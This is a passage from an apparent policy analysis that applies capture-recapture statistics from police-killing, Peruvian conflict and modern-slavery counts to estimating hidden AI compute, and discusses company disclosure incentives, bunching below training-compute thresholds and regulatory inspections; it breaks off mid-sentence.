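A better American list appeared in 2015, when the *Guardian* began compiling police killings from news reports. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared that list with the year's official death records. It found 487 deaths on both lists, 599 only on the *Guardian*'s and 36 only in the official records. The two-list estimate adds 44 deaths missing from both, for a total of 1,166. By that estimate, the *Guardian* had found 93 percent of the deaths and the official records included 45 percent.

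*Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* notes that the state has a conflict of interest because it is responsible both for the violence and for reporting it. Most of the errors Feldman and colleagues found in official records were police shootings recorded as ordinary assaults. Of 46 deaths after police used a Taser, the records identified only six as caused by police. Journalists have documented cases in which police withheld documents from death investigators or pressured them, but nobody knows how common this is.

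The 2015 count gives a rough check on the earlier estimates:

| Estimate | Deaths per year |
|---|---|
| BJS and FBI lists, assumed independent | 928 |
| Same lists, allowing for silent agencies | about 1,200 |
| Same lists, allowing for dependence | 1,250 |
| Same lists, allowing for both | about 1,600 |
| *Guardian* list and death records, 2015 | 1,166 |

Dividing Lum and Ball's total by eight years gives 1,250 a year. Feldman and colleagues' article originally gave this figure as 1,500, and *Correction* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) fixed the error. The figure of 1,600 is higher because Lum and Ball suggested that agencies that reported nothing could add another 30 percent.

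If police killed about as many people each year in the earlier period as in 2015, the basic two-list estimate was about a fifth too low. Either correction brings it close to the 2015 figure, but applying both raises it too far. The comparison supports the critics' view that the basic estimate was too low, but it can't show whether the main reason was agencies that didn't report or dependence between the lists. The definitions also differ somewhat, since the FBI list covers only killings that police considered justified.

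Dependence matters much less when one list is nearly complete. An odds ratio of 2.5 raises Feldman and colleagues' total from 1,166 to only 1,233. They seem to be mistaken in calling this the maximum plausible number. They used a log odds ratio of 0.93, which they described as the highest value in Lum and Ball's paper. In that paper, 0.93 appears to be the share of Kosovo's list pairs that were positively dependent, and the chart of individual pairs extends to much higher values. An odds ratio of 10 would still raise the 2015 total by only about a third, to 1,560, but it would more than triple the estimate from the BJS and FBI lists, to about 25,000.

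Two lists can miss the same cases even if one of them is nearly complete. Reporters and death investigators both rely on what police tell them, so a killing that police never disclosed could easily be missing from both lists.

BJS suspended its program in 2014 and restarted it in 2015 with a systematic search of news articles and a survey of police agencies, medical examiners and coroners. Banks, Ruddle and colleagues report in *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16* that the search found 379 possible deaths from June to August 2015. Officials showed that two of these people were alive and reported 48 other deaths, bringing the total to 425. The researchers could not find news coverage of 34 of the 48. For 24 of the deaths in the news, an agency replied that it had no record of the person. A later pilot study, NCJRS's *Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2019), found that searching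 public sources was enough to identify most homicides by police, while the surveys helped identify accidents, suicides and natural deaths.

### Peru's truth commission

In Peru, the dispute was about who did the killing as well as how many people died. The government fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, from 1980 to 2000. A truth commission had about 24,000 records, which named 21,951 different victims. In 2003 it estimated that 69,280 people had been killed, with a 95 percent interval of 61,007 to 77,551. It attributed 46 percent of the deaths to the Shining Path, 30 percent to the state and 24 percent to others, including unknown killers.

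The lists gave very different impressions of who was responsible. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, give these counts:

| List | Killed by the Shining Path | Killed by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Truth commission's own | 9,034 | 6,056 |
| National ombudsman | 198 | 3,620 |
| COMISEDH (human rights group) | 78 | 2,933 |
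| CNDDHH (human rights group) | 110 | 1,865 |
| CEDAP (one district only) | 294 | 664 |
| Red Cross | 27 | 65 |
| Government survey, published in 2006 | 12,442 | 6,109 |

The commission didn't have the 2006 survey. Its five outside lists had only 707 entries for victims of the Shining Path, too few to estimate that group directly. It therefore estimated the number of victims of both sides together and subtracted its separate estimate for the state's victims.

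An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each side killed 1,000 people. The commission's list has 20 percent of the state's victims and 50 percent of the Shining Path's, while a human rights list has 50 percent and 5 percent. For the state's victims, the two-list formula gives 200 × 500 ÷ 100 = 1,000, which is correct. For both sides together, it gives 700 × 550 ÷ 125 = 3,080, but the true number is 2,000. Subtracting the state's 1,000 leaves 2,080 for the Shining Path, more than twice the true number, because combining the two sides made the lists negatively dependent. The commission combined its outside sources, giving three lists in all, and used log-linear models, which can correct for some of this dependence, but nobody could test how well they corrected for it.

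In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón re-estimated the deaths without the subtraction. He put the total at about 48,000, with only 18,341 killed by the Shining Path and a much larger share killed by the state. Manrique-Vallier and Ball replied that his figure for the Shining Path was impossible because it was lower than the number of deaths already documented. But the lists, including the 2006 survey, name 17,687 victims of the Shining Path, slightly fewer than Rendón's estimate. The count exceeds his estimate only if it includes about 1,900 victims whose killers the records don't identify but whom Manrique-Vallier and colleagues' model assigns to the Shining Path.

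Rendón answered that the count of known victims, 17,687, was closer to his estimate than to the commission's 31,331. But that count is only a minimum, so an estimate's closeness to it is not evidence that the estimate is right.

The 2006 survey allows a better test, because it covers the same deaths and the commission's estimate did not use it. The older lists named 9,336 victims of the Shining Path. If the survey was independent of them, its share of names that were already known should match the share of all victims that the older lists had found:

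| Assumed number killed by the Shining Path | Expected share already known |
|---|---|
| 31,331 (commission) | 30% |
| 18,341 (Rendón) | 51% |

The actual share was 33 percent, or 4,090 of 12,442. This is much closer to the share that the commission's estimate implies, and the two-list formula gives a total of about 28,400. If the lists were positively dependent, the true number would be higher.

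If Manrique-Vallier and colleagues missed matches between lists, the true number of victims would be lower than they estimated. The survey's digital archive was lost, so they had to rebuild it from published documents with text-recognition software, then match victims by name, date and place. They would have had to miss more than a third of the true matches for Rendón's figure to fit. Pitenin's first comparison of restaurant lists in Bali missed nearly half, so this is possible, but it seems unlikely because the names were checked manually.

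Manrique-Vallier and colleagues also made new estimates from all seven lists, which together name 34,962 victims. They used a latent-class model, which needs a starting assumption about victims' chances of being listed, and tried two:

| | Listing assumed somewhat likely | Almost no assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by the Shining Path | 33,736 | 34,267 |
| Killed by the state | 22,331 | 29,391 |
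| All deaths | 58,234 | 65,958 |
| Chance that the Shining Path killed more than the state | nearly 100% | 90% |

Both totals are fairly close to the commission's. Much of the data is new, but all three authors had worked on the 2003 estimate, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The state's share was much less stable than the total. In a first attempt that didn't separate regions, the model estimated that the state had killed 33,840 people, more than the roughly 30,000 it gave for the Shining Path. Dividing the country into 12 regions cut the state's figure to 17,621 and barely changed the Shining Path's. These figures leave out victims whose killers are unknown. Two of the three researchers ran the later calculations and didn't show the results to the third, who drew the boundaries, to avoid the regions being chosen to give a preferred answer.

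### Modern slavery in the United Kingdom

A 2014 British government estimate put the number of victims of modern slavery at 10,000 to 13,000, using lists from organizations such as the police, local councils and charities. Whitehead and co-authors argued that such data do not meet the method's assumptions. One likely problem is that these organizations refer victims to one another. Someone the police find may then join a charity's list, which creates overlap even if both organizations rarely find anyone in hiding.

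Binette and Steorts found that the British estimate is sensitive to a statistical threshold, which is another reason to doubt it. It is the weakest of the three estimates, because nothing like the *Guardian*'s list or Peru's 2006 survey exists to check it against.

### Known totals

Researchers can seldom check such an estimate against a complete count. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues say that complete information exists for a "vanishingly small number" of conflicts, and cite an evaluation of a database of victims in Kosovo as an exception. Tests on computer records are easier to arrange because a program can keep the true count. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, the intervals usually contained the true number, but they failed when the chance of losing a record depended on what was being recorded, and the output gave no sign of the failure.

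Deliberate concealment is likely to cause this kind of failure. If a company hides its largest site, whether a record is missing depends on the site's size, and the resulting estimate may look as precise as any other.

### Hidden compute

Epoch AI's inventory of data centers covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, close to the 49 percent of deaths that the BJS program covered. An estimate based on comparing the inventory with another list of similar coverage would probably be as sensitive to dependence between the lists as the BJS estimate was. If researchers could raise one list's coverage to 90 percent, as the *Guardian* did, the estimate would depend much less on the odds ratio.

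The treatment of police agencies that didn't report doesn't transfer well to AI. Those agencies were probably smaller than average, so assuming they were average gave a reasonable upper limit on the number of deaths. The AI companies that publish least include some of the largest users of compute, so the same assumption could give a total that is far too low.

Peru's experience is most relevant to estimates for individual companies. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covered Meta far better than Google. Suppose a second list were much better at finding Google's sites than Meta's. Combining the two companies would then create the same negative dependence as combining the victims of both sides in Peru, and the estimate would be too high. An analyst should estimate each company separately, but may find too few sites on both lists to do so. If the analyst instead subtracts one company's estimate from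 a combined total, every error in that total carries over into the other company's figure.

There are also far fewer data centers than deaths, so an estimate of how many are hidden would be less precise. The BJS and FBI lists had 5,324 deaths between them, and Lum and Ball's interval for the number on neither list, assuming the lists were independent, was 1,831 to 2,131. With about a hundredth as many entries (17 on both lists, 19 on only one and 17 on only the other), the estimate would be 19 on neither, with an interval of 7 to 48 by Sadinle's method. Data centers also differ greatly in size, so the number of hidden sites, unlike a count of deaths, would not be enough to measure what is missing.

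Compute has a big advantage here because chip sales provide an outside total. Suppose that sites on both of two lists have 3 million H100e, sites only on the first have 4 million, and sites only on the second have 3 million. If the lists are independent, another 4 × 3 ÷ 3 = 4 million is unseen, for a total of 14 million. If sales data show that 20 million H100e are running, the unseen amount is 10 million, or 2.5 times what independence implies. The analyst can then measure the dependence between the lists instead of using an estimate from other countries.

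This measurement depends on the accuracy of the sales total and the assumed installation delay. An analyst who underestimates the delay could mistake chips in warehouses for hidden data centers. If the 20 million is the amount sold and 26 percent of it is not yet installed, as a one-quarter delay would imply at the growth rate used earlier, only 14.8 million is running. The unseen amount is then 4.8 million, only 1.2 times what independence implies.

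An analyst might also measure the dependence between lists in a country with good sales records and apply it to one with a lot of smuggling, much as Lum and Ball applied foreign values to the United States. The result would probably be too low, because smugglers try harder than ordinary owners to stay off every list.

The sales total is much less useful for estimating how compute is divided between developers. When a developer rents existing chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, the sales total doesn't change, and a list of sites would show the new user only if its compilers knew who the tenant was.

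## What companies gain by disclosing, withholding or misstating

An AI company may want investors to think it has a lot of compute and regulators to think it has little, so whether an undisclosed figure is more likely to be large or small depends partly on which audience the company was trying to influence. By contrast, police records of killings by officers mostly err toward undercounting, because a police force has no reason to report more killings than its officers committed.

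### The unraveling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that companies can't gain by staying silent. Suppose five cloud companies have 100,000, 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000 H100e. Customers prefer large providers. They know these five figures, but not which company has which. Any company can publish its figure for free, with proof.

If nobody publishes, customers assume that each company has the average, 300,000. The largest company has 500,000, so it publishes to correct the underestimate. The other four average 250,000, which gives the company with 400,000 a reason to publish too. The average for the silent companies then falls to 200,000, and the company with 300,000 publishes. That lowers the average to 150,000, and the company with 200,000 publishes. The last company can stay silent, but customers now know that it has 100,000.

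Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for AI compute, disclosure laws would be mostly unnecessary, and analysts could assume the worst about every missing figure. But the worst figure is the smallest one only because these customers prefer large providers. If the five companies wanted to look small, perhaps to avoid a rule for large operators, the smallest would publish first, and the last company still withholding its figure would be the one with 500,000.

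Many companies choose not to disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin note in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015) that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city sends them a scorecard to display.

### Why unraveling stops

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops partway if disclosing harms the company. Suppose publishing harms each company as much as a drop of 120,000 H100e in customers' estimate of its compute. The two largest companies still publish. Publishing would raise customers' estimate for the company with 300,000 H100e by only 100,000, so it stays silent, as do the two smaller ones. Customers can't tell whether a silent company has very little compute or a moderate amount that isn't worth revealing.

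IT之家 reports that AI developers generally keep training compute secret because of competition. That reason doesn't show whether the secret figures are large or small. Rivals would learn from a very large figure how much they need to spend to keep up, and from a surprisingly small one that better training methods exist.

Ronald Dye's 1985 explanation is that readers may not know whether a company has the figure. Suppose there are ten companies, two of each size, and one in each pair has never worked out its total. Those five stay silent. Of the other five, the two with 100,000 and 200,000 H100e gain by staying silent too, because readers who can't tell the seven silent companies apart would credit each with their average, about 257,000. The companies with 300,000 or more still publish.

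Dye explains silence by outsiders' uncertainty about whether a company has the information to disclose. This doesn't fit training compute very well, because developers have to track it to know which laws apply to them. The explanation may fit a lab inside a larger company. Epoch AI isn't sure how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports Google's core business, and Google may not have a single agreed figure either.

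A company may also withhold a good figure because publishing it would make it harder to explain its silence later, when the figure is worse. Jin and colleagues mention this reason, and it could matter for AI. If Anthropic doesn't repeat its statement about training compute for its 2027 models, readers may suspect that training them took more than 10^26 FLOP.

### Readers who trust silence too much

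Unraveling also requires readers to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin and colleagues tested whether people do this by having 324 participants play a game in pairs. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth.

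In theory, senders should reveal every number except 1. In practice, they revealed 4s and 5s about 95 percent of the time but hid most of their 2s. Senders gained by hiding a 2 because receivers guessed too high. Receivers understood that senders almost never revealed a 1, but they underestimated how often senders revealed 2s and 3s.

Practice alone didn't fix this over the game's 45 rounds. Play approached the theoretical result only when players learned the true number after every round. In another version, players took turns in both roles and learned the overall disclosure rates near the end, but many who were shrewd as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

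Outsiders who estimate AI compute rarely get feedback like this. Anthropic's statement is one of the few exceptions, though it gave them only an upper limit on a figure they had guessed. Their guesses were generally too high, like the receivers' in the experiment. But the senders wanted high guesses, and nobody has shown that Anthropic did. Analysts also have more time and information than the players had, so the experiment is a better guide to the kind of mistake people make than to its size.

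### Claims without proof

The senders in the experiment couldn't lie. If companies can make claims without proof or penalty (what economists call cheap talk), one with 100,000 H100e can claim 500,000. Customers then have no reason to believe a company that really has 500,000, and unraveling never starts.

Some company statements about compute are easier to check than others. Auditors examine a listed company's accounts, and satellite images can show whether a building exists, but nobody can check a promise about next year's capacity when the company makes it.

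Khazna's site in Ajman shows how far off such a promise can be. In October 2024 the company said it would complete the data center within 15 months. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning, which would have meant April 2026 at the earliest. Khazna's later date for the first phase, December 2026, is well within that range. The study suggests that companies may think more about marketing early in a project, but it also mentions changed plans and unexpected delays. There is no evidence that Khazna knew its first date was wrong, but an analyst can discount such dates without knowing why companies miss them.

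### Looking large and looking small

Large computing capacity appeals to investors, who may see it as a sign of future revenue, and to customers who need a reliable supply. It may also discourage rivals. But a company near a legal threshold, under an export-control investigation or in a dispute with local residents has reasons to make its capacity look small.

These conflicting motives can prevent unraveling even if disclosure is free and every claim comes with proof. Suppose there are again two companies of each size, one that wants to look large and one that wants to look small. Readers don't know which is which, so they start by assuming 300,000 H100e for everyone. The companies with 400,000 and 500,000 that want to look large publish, as do those with 100,000 and 200,000 that want to look small. The six silent companies still average 300,000, so their silence doesn't change readers' estimate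 and none of them has a reason to publish. If readers knew each company's motive, they could judge the two groups separately, and unraveling would occur in both.

Inferring the direction of an error from motive alone is risky. OpenAI's memo to its investors, the main basis for Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute, put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI calls this figure potentially biased and allows for error in either direction, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, even though one might expect a company to understate a rival's capacity when writing to investors.

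Other evidence suggests that the memo's figure was, if anything, too high. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42 percent of what OpenAI spent. The same share of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would be 0.8 gigawatts. That is probably too low, because the Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic had over 0.6 gigawatts by itself, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips. Epoch AI suggests that spending may understate Anthropic's capacity because the capacity grew mostly late in the year or the chips were cheaper. Raising the memo's figure to correct for OpenAI's presumed motive would probably have made the estimate worse.

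IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the 10^26 threshold in Californian and New York law to 10^25 for large developers, even though the company placed most of the year's Claude models below the current threshold and might be expected to defend it. Sam McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That claim could also appeal to investors.

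A company can look large by one measure, such as its compute spending, and small by another, such as its training figure, without misstating either. By Josh You's figures, Anthropic paid $433 million for compute in all of 2023 and now pays more than 20 times that in a quarter.

Developers also sometimes respond to one another's disclosures. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an unreleased one. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve included three unreleased models.

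This only slightly resembles unraveling, because readers can't use the curves to rank the companies. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A third company that stayed silent would therefore not look worse than the other two. Kaplan presents Anthropic's disclosure as a contribution to shared measures for pacing AI development, in response to Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits.

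It is harder to tell why DeepSeek's model documents don't mention Huawei chips. Ríos and colleagues say that DeepSeek trained V3 entirely on Nvidia chips, and that reports suggest it used both Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4. They also cite a report that Chinese authorities urged the company to use Huawei's. Disclosing the use of Huawei chips could therefore please Chinese officials, while mentioning Nvidia chips could interest US export-control officials. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), does document its use of Huawei chips, but none of this shows why DeepSeek's documents leave them out.

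The unpermitted gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site also show why an analyst should separate an error from its motive. The Federation of American Scientists calls them a clear violation of the permits but doesn't say why xAI installed them. Wanting power quickly would explain the turbines just as well as wanting to look small.

Whether missing information suggests a small or large amount of compute also depends on what is missing. Companies tend to publicize their largest data centers, so a site missing from the lists is more likely to be small. Epoch AI notes that models with less training compute are less likely to have public documentation, but among well-known recent models, the missing figures are mostly for frontier ones. An analyst who estimates a single relationship between model size and nondisclosure would be combining little-known small models with well-known large ones, and could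 get the wrong correction for both.

### Bunching below a threshold

A legal threshold gives companies a specific reason to report a figure just below it. Economists call the resulting cluster of figures bunching. The economist Henrik Kleven reviewed the methods for measuring it in 2016, mostly with examples from tax data. An analyst counts taxpayers in narrow bands of income and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold. The curve then predicts how many taxpayers those bands would contain without the threshold:

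excess below the threshold = actual count − predicted count

Crossing a compute threshold brings a set of duties all at once, so there should also be a gap in reported runs just above it. Suppose the curve predicts 10 training runs in each tenth of an order of magnitude around 10^26 FLOP. If developers report 22 runs in the band just below and only 4 in each of the next two bands, there are 12 extra runs below and 12 missing above. Chance typically changes a count of 10 by about 3, so it would be unlikely to explain these differences. The analyst also has to allow for people reporting round numbers, since 10^26 is one.

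Even a small administrative burden can lead firms to bunch below a threshold. Luksic and Mittal (2019), in *Red Tape?*, studied value-added tax in Delhi, where a firm's self-reported turnover determined how often it had to file returns. Firms bunched below the thresholds at every level. The Californian and New York laws also mainly require companies to publish and report information.

Bunching just below a threshold doesn't show whether companies stayed below it or only reported that they did. In France, many labor laws apply to firms with 50 or more employees, and far more firms declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2013) assumed that firms actually stayed smaller because of the laws. It estimated that the laws cost less than 1 percent of GDP if wages can adjust freely and more than 5 percent if wages can't fall.

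The French research institute IPP (2022) disputes that reading. When its researchers counted employees from administrative records, the spike at 49 disappeared. The underlying working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, concludes that many employers misreport their size, partly because there is no substantial penalty. This evidence seems stronger because it compares reported sizes with a separate count, while the tax returns alone would fit both explanations.

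Regulators would face the same ambiguity if many developers reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP, because some might have trained smaller models to stay below the threshold and others might have left part of the training out of the count.

At present, too few compute figures are disclosed to detect whether training runs bunch just below the threshold. The leading developers publish none, and outside estimates are too imprecise. Even with Epoch AI's best confidence grade, the estimate for a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP could plausibly fall anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26, so estimates for a sharp cluster of such runs would spread over almost a full order of magnitude.

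More models would make an excess just below 10^26 FLOP only slightly easier to detect. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If every developer published exact figures, and the models were spread evenly between 10^25 and 10^27, each tenth of an order of magnitude would contain about 5 to 15 of them. The band just below 10^26 would then need about 90 percent more models than predicted at the low end of the forecast, or 50 percent more at the high end, for the excess to be twice the typical chance variation.

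Anthropic's statement is not good evidence of bunching, because 机器之心 reports that many of the models were far below 10^26, and bunching would put them just under it. Developers that have already trained a model above the threshold also have less reason to stay below it. California's law covers a developer once it has trained one such model, so keeping the next model below the threshold would avoid only the duties that apply to each new model.

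### Truthful reports with different totals

Two honest reports can also differ because the companies counted different things. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for a model's pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 4 × 10^25 for experiments and failed attempts. It could report training compute of 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining alone, 9 × 10^25 with reinforcement learning included, or 13 × 10^25 for all three, and only the last total is above 10^26. Under California's rule, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, which removes part of this ambiguity.

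The starting point of a model's training can also be unclear. In backslashN's LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that OpenAI and Anthropic often continue training existing models, and that one Claude model may have learned partly from a larger one. Readers need to know whether a reported compute total includes the earlier training.

Operation counts also depend on the number format. According to Nesov, 8-bit arithmetic is usually twice as fast as 16-bit on older chips but 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The same Rubin chips running for the same time at the same utilization would therefore perform 4.4 times as many operations in 8-bit. The format also affects capacity estimates, because a Rubin chip counts as 2.2 times as many H100e at the 8-bit speeds Epoch AI uses as it would at 16-bit speeds.

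For capacity, the biggest difference is between the chips a company owns and the chips it uses. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so either company could truthfully report that it owns almost none.

Even the amount used depends on how the companies treat customers who reach their models through a cloud provider. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve these customers and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue from such sales and didn't pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it includes these chips for Anthropic, where they are about 10 percent of the total, and excludes them for OpenAI. For OpenAI they might add up to 25 percent. Treating both companies the same way changes the comparison for the end of 2025:

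| Chips serving cloud providers' customers | OpenAI, H100e | Anthropic, H100e | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following each company's accounting | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Excluded for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 62% |
| Included for both | up to 2.18 million | 1.19 million | as low as 55% |

### Incentives and the direction of error

Companies may change what they do or report once they know how others will use the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its compute among uses. Anthropic expects these figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down. The change could be entirely real, with companies moving chips from one use to another, but Dean and Larsen (2026) warn in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a slowdown would also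 create a strong incentive to manipulate the reports.

A published correction for missing figures can have a similar effect. Suppose a regulator announces that it will assume 400,000 H100e for any of the five cloud companies that doesn't disclose its total. If the companies want to look small, those with 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 will disclose theirs. The other two average 450,000, so the assumption is too low. If the companies want to look large, only the one with 500,000 will disclose its total. The other four average 250,000, so the assumption is 60 percent too high. A correction that was accurate for past disclosures may become inaccurate once companies know about it.

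Overstatement can lower estimates from several lists as well as raise them. Suppose companies announce five sites in the invented three-list example but never build them. If all five appear on only one list, the estimated total rises from 123 to between 136 and 147, depending on the list. If they appear on all three, it rises to 145. If they all appear on the same two lists, the extra overlap lowers the estimate to between 110 and 118.

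The table below gives the direction of error when an analyst uses companies' figures as reported. The last column assumes that companies are less likely to disclose larger amounts.

| Method and what it estimates | Companies understate | Companies overstate | Silence rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual: compute with no known owner | Too high, because the analyst traces too little to known owners | Too low, because the analyst traces too much to them | Correct, but easy to misread, because large and well-known owners remain in it |
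| Site coverage: share of compute at unseen sites | Too high, because known sites seem to have less compute than they do | Too low, because known sites seem to have more | Correct if the sales total is right, but the unseen sites are larger than the known ones suggest |
| Two lists: total compute at all sites | Too low, because each listed site adds too little and some may seem too small to list | Too high, because listed sites add too much and unbuilt ones add false entries | Too low, because both lists tend to miss the same large sites |
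| Several lists: total compute at all sites | Too low, for the same reasons as with two lists | Usually too high, but unbuilt sites on only some of the lists can lower the estimate | Too low, but less so if one list doesn't depend on what companies disclose |
| Correction for figures missing not at random: total training compute | Too low, because the analyst bases the missing figures on the disclosed ones | Too high, for the same reason | Too low if the assumed gap between silent and disclosed models is too small, and too high if it is too large |

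## Whether oversight can rest on estimates or needs audited reports

Regulators can use estimates now, without any company's consent, to help choose where to inspect first. But legal duties apply to specific companies and models, and estimates have the largest errors at that level. Epoch AI's total for Nvidia's recent chips was only 7 or 8 percent too low, while its estimate for OpenAI could be off by more than 25 percent, and even its most confident estimates for single models could be off by a factor of three.

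### A model near the threshold

Suppose the best outside estimate of a model's training compute is 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with a standard error of a factor of three. That is a fairly typical error, since Epoch AI's "confident" and "likely" grades imply standard errors of about a factor of two and a factor of four. On a log scale, the legal threshold of 10^26 is 0.22 above the estimate, and the standard error is 0.48. If the errors follow a bell curve,

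chance that the model is above 10^26 = 1 − Φ(0.22 ÷ 0.48) ≈ 32%

An official who treated the model as above the threshold would be wrong about two times in three, and one who ignored it would be wrong about one time in three. The better choice depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed case costs M and a false alarm costs F, acting is cheaper on average when

chance × M > (1 − chance) × F, which means chance > F ÷ (F + M)

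At 32 percent, the official should act if a missed case is more than about 2.1 times as costly as a false alarm.

| Cost of a missed case | Act if the chance is above | Lowest estimate that justifies acting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a false alarm | 9% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times a false alarm | 25% | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| A tenth of a false alarm | 91% | 4.3 × 10^26 |

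The harm a false alarm does depends mostly on how the official responds. Asking a developer for its compute figure is a small burden, because developers have to track it anyway. A fine or a public accusation could seriously harm a company that was below the threshold. An estimate can therefore be strong enough to justify asking for the figure but too weak to justify a penalty. In the European Union, the AI Office can request the figure. California and New York don't require developers to file it, so officials there have nothing to check an estimate against.

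This calculation assumes that estimates are right on average, which may not be true for some companies. Anthropic's December 2026 statement suggests that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude. If estimates for a developer's models are typically twice the true value, the corrected estimate in the example is 0.3 × 10^26 and the chance that the model is above the threshold falls to 14 percent. An official who considers a missed case three times as bad as a false alarm would then take no action on the model.

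Estimates are more useful for groups of models than for individual ones. If 20 models each have a 32 percent chance of being above 10^26 FLOP and the errors are independent, the expected number above is 6.4, and the true number is very likely between 3 and 10. A legislature could use that range to judge how many models a new rule would cover, but an enforcement officer couldn't use it to tell which models are above the threshold.

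### Smaller training runs and smaller errors

Better training methods make the problem harder because they reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. The table shows the H100e needed for a 90-day run as a share of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates had been sold by the end of 2025.

| Training compute | H100e needed for 90 days | Share of the world total |
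|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 1.6% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.0016% |

Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft international agreements that would ban training runs above a set size. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24.

An error of 1 percent in the world total is about 200,000 H100e, enough for six simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. The million H100e that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain untraced would be enough for about 30. One such run needs about 0.16 percent of the world total, and no sales-based estimate is likely to be that accurate, so a regulator can't rule out a single hidden run of this size by improving the estimate of the world total.

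Plan A, a proposal for international control of AI, would let researchers publish better training methods, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. This worries backslashN, who points to Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. If leading models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough to exploit the published methods, or may be soon.

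The ability to complete a final training run may overstate what a small hidden cluster could do, because that run is a small part of a developer's work. Most of the rest goes into finding out what to train. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from research that used fewer than eight H100e. But it also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need much more compute to find out which are worth using. A hidden group with 32,000 H100e could probably repeat a published training recipe more easily than invent its own.

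The requirement is also still falling. If it fell threefold each year, a run that needs 32,000 H100e now would need about 3,600 in two years, well below the size that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten add that new methods for training across distant sites with little communication could let an operator split even that number among several buildings.

### A second list that is independent by design

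A body with legal powers could collect better data instead of correcting poor data. Census offices have done this for decades. After a census, they send interviewers who haven't seen the returns to a random sample of small areas to list everyone living there. They then compare the two lists to find what share of people the census missed.

A regulator could do the same for data centers. Suppose an existing inventory lists 120 AI sites in a country. The regulator divides the country into 400 areas, picks 60 at random, and sends inspectors who can enter buildings and read electricity records. They find 30 AI sites, of which 18 are in the inventory. The inventory's coverage is then 60 percent, and the estimated total is 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 sites.

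The arithmetic is the same as for any two overlapping lists, but the independence assumption is much safer. Inspectors visit randomly chosen areas, so whether a site is in the inventory doesn't affect its chance of being in the sample. The odds ratio between the lists should be 1 if inspectors find every site in the areas they search.

The estimate will still be too low if the inspectors miss sites. If they overlooked five, none of which was in the inventory, the sampled areas really had 35 sites, the inventory covered 51 percent of them, and the country has 233. Powers of entry matter because an inspector who can only look from the street will tend to miss the same unmarked warehouses as everyone else.

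The sample is also small. With 30 sites, a 95 percent interval for the total runs from about 160 to 280. Because a few large sites can hold most of a country's compute, the regulator would do better to search every area with a very large electrical load and sample only the rest.

Random selection would help with training figures too. If outside estimates have a standard error of a factor of three, a regulator could compare them with exact figures for ten randomly chosen models and measure their average bias with a standard error of about a factor of 1.4. It could then adjust the estimates for all the other models accordingly, although each would keep its own error.

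### Random inspections

Inspections can also be used to catch undeclared sites directly. If k of N sites contain undeclared AI compute and inspectors visit n at random, then

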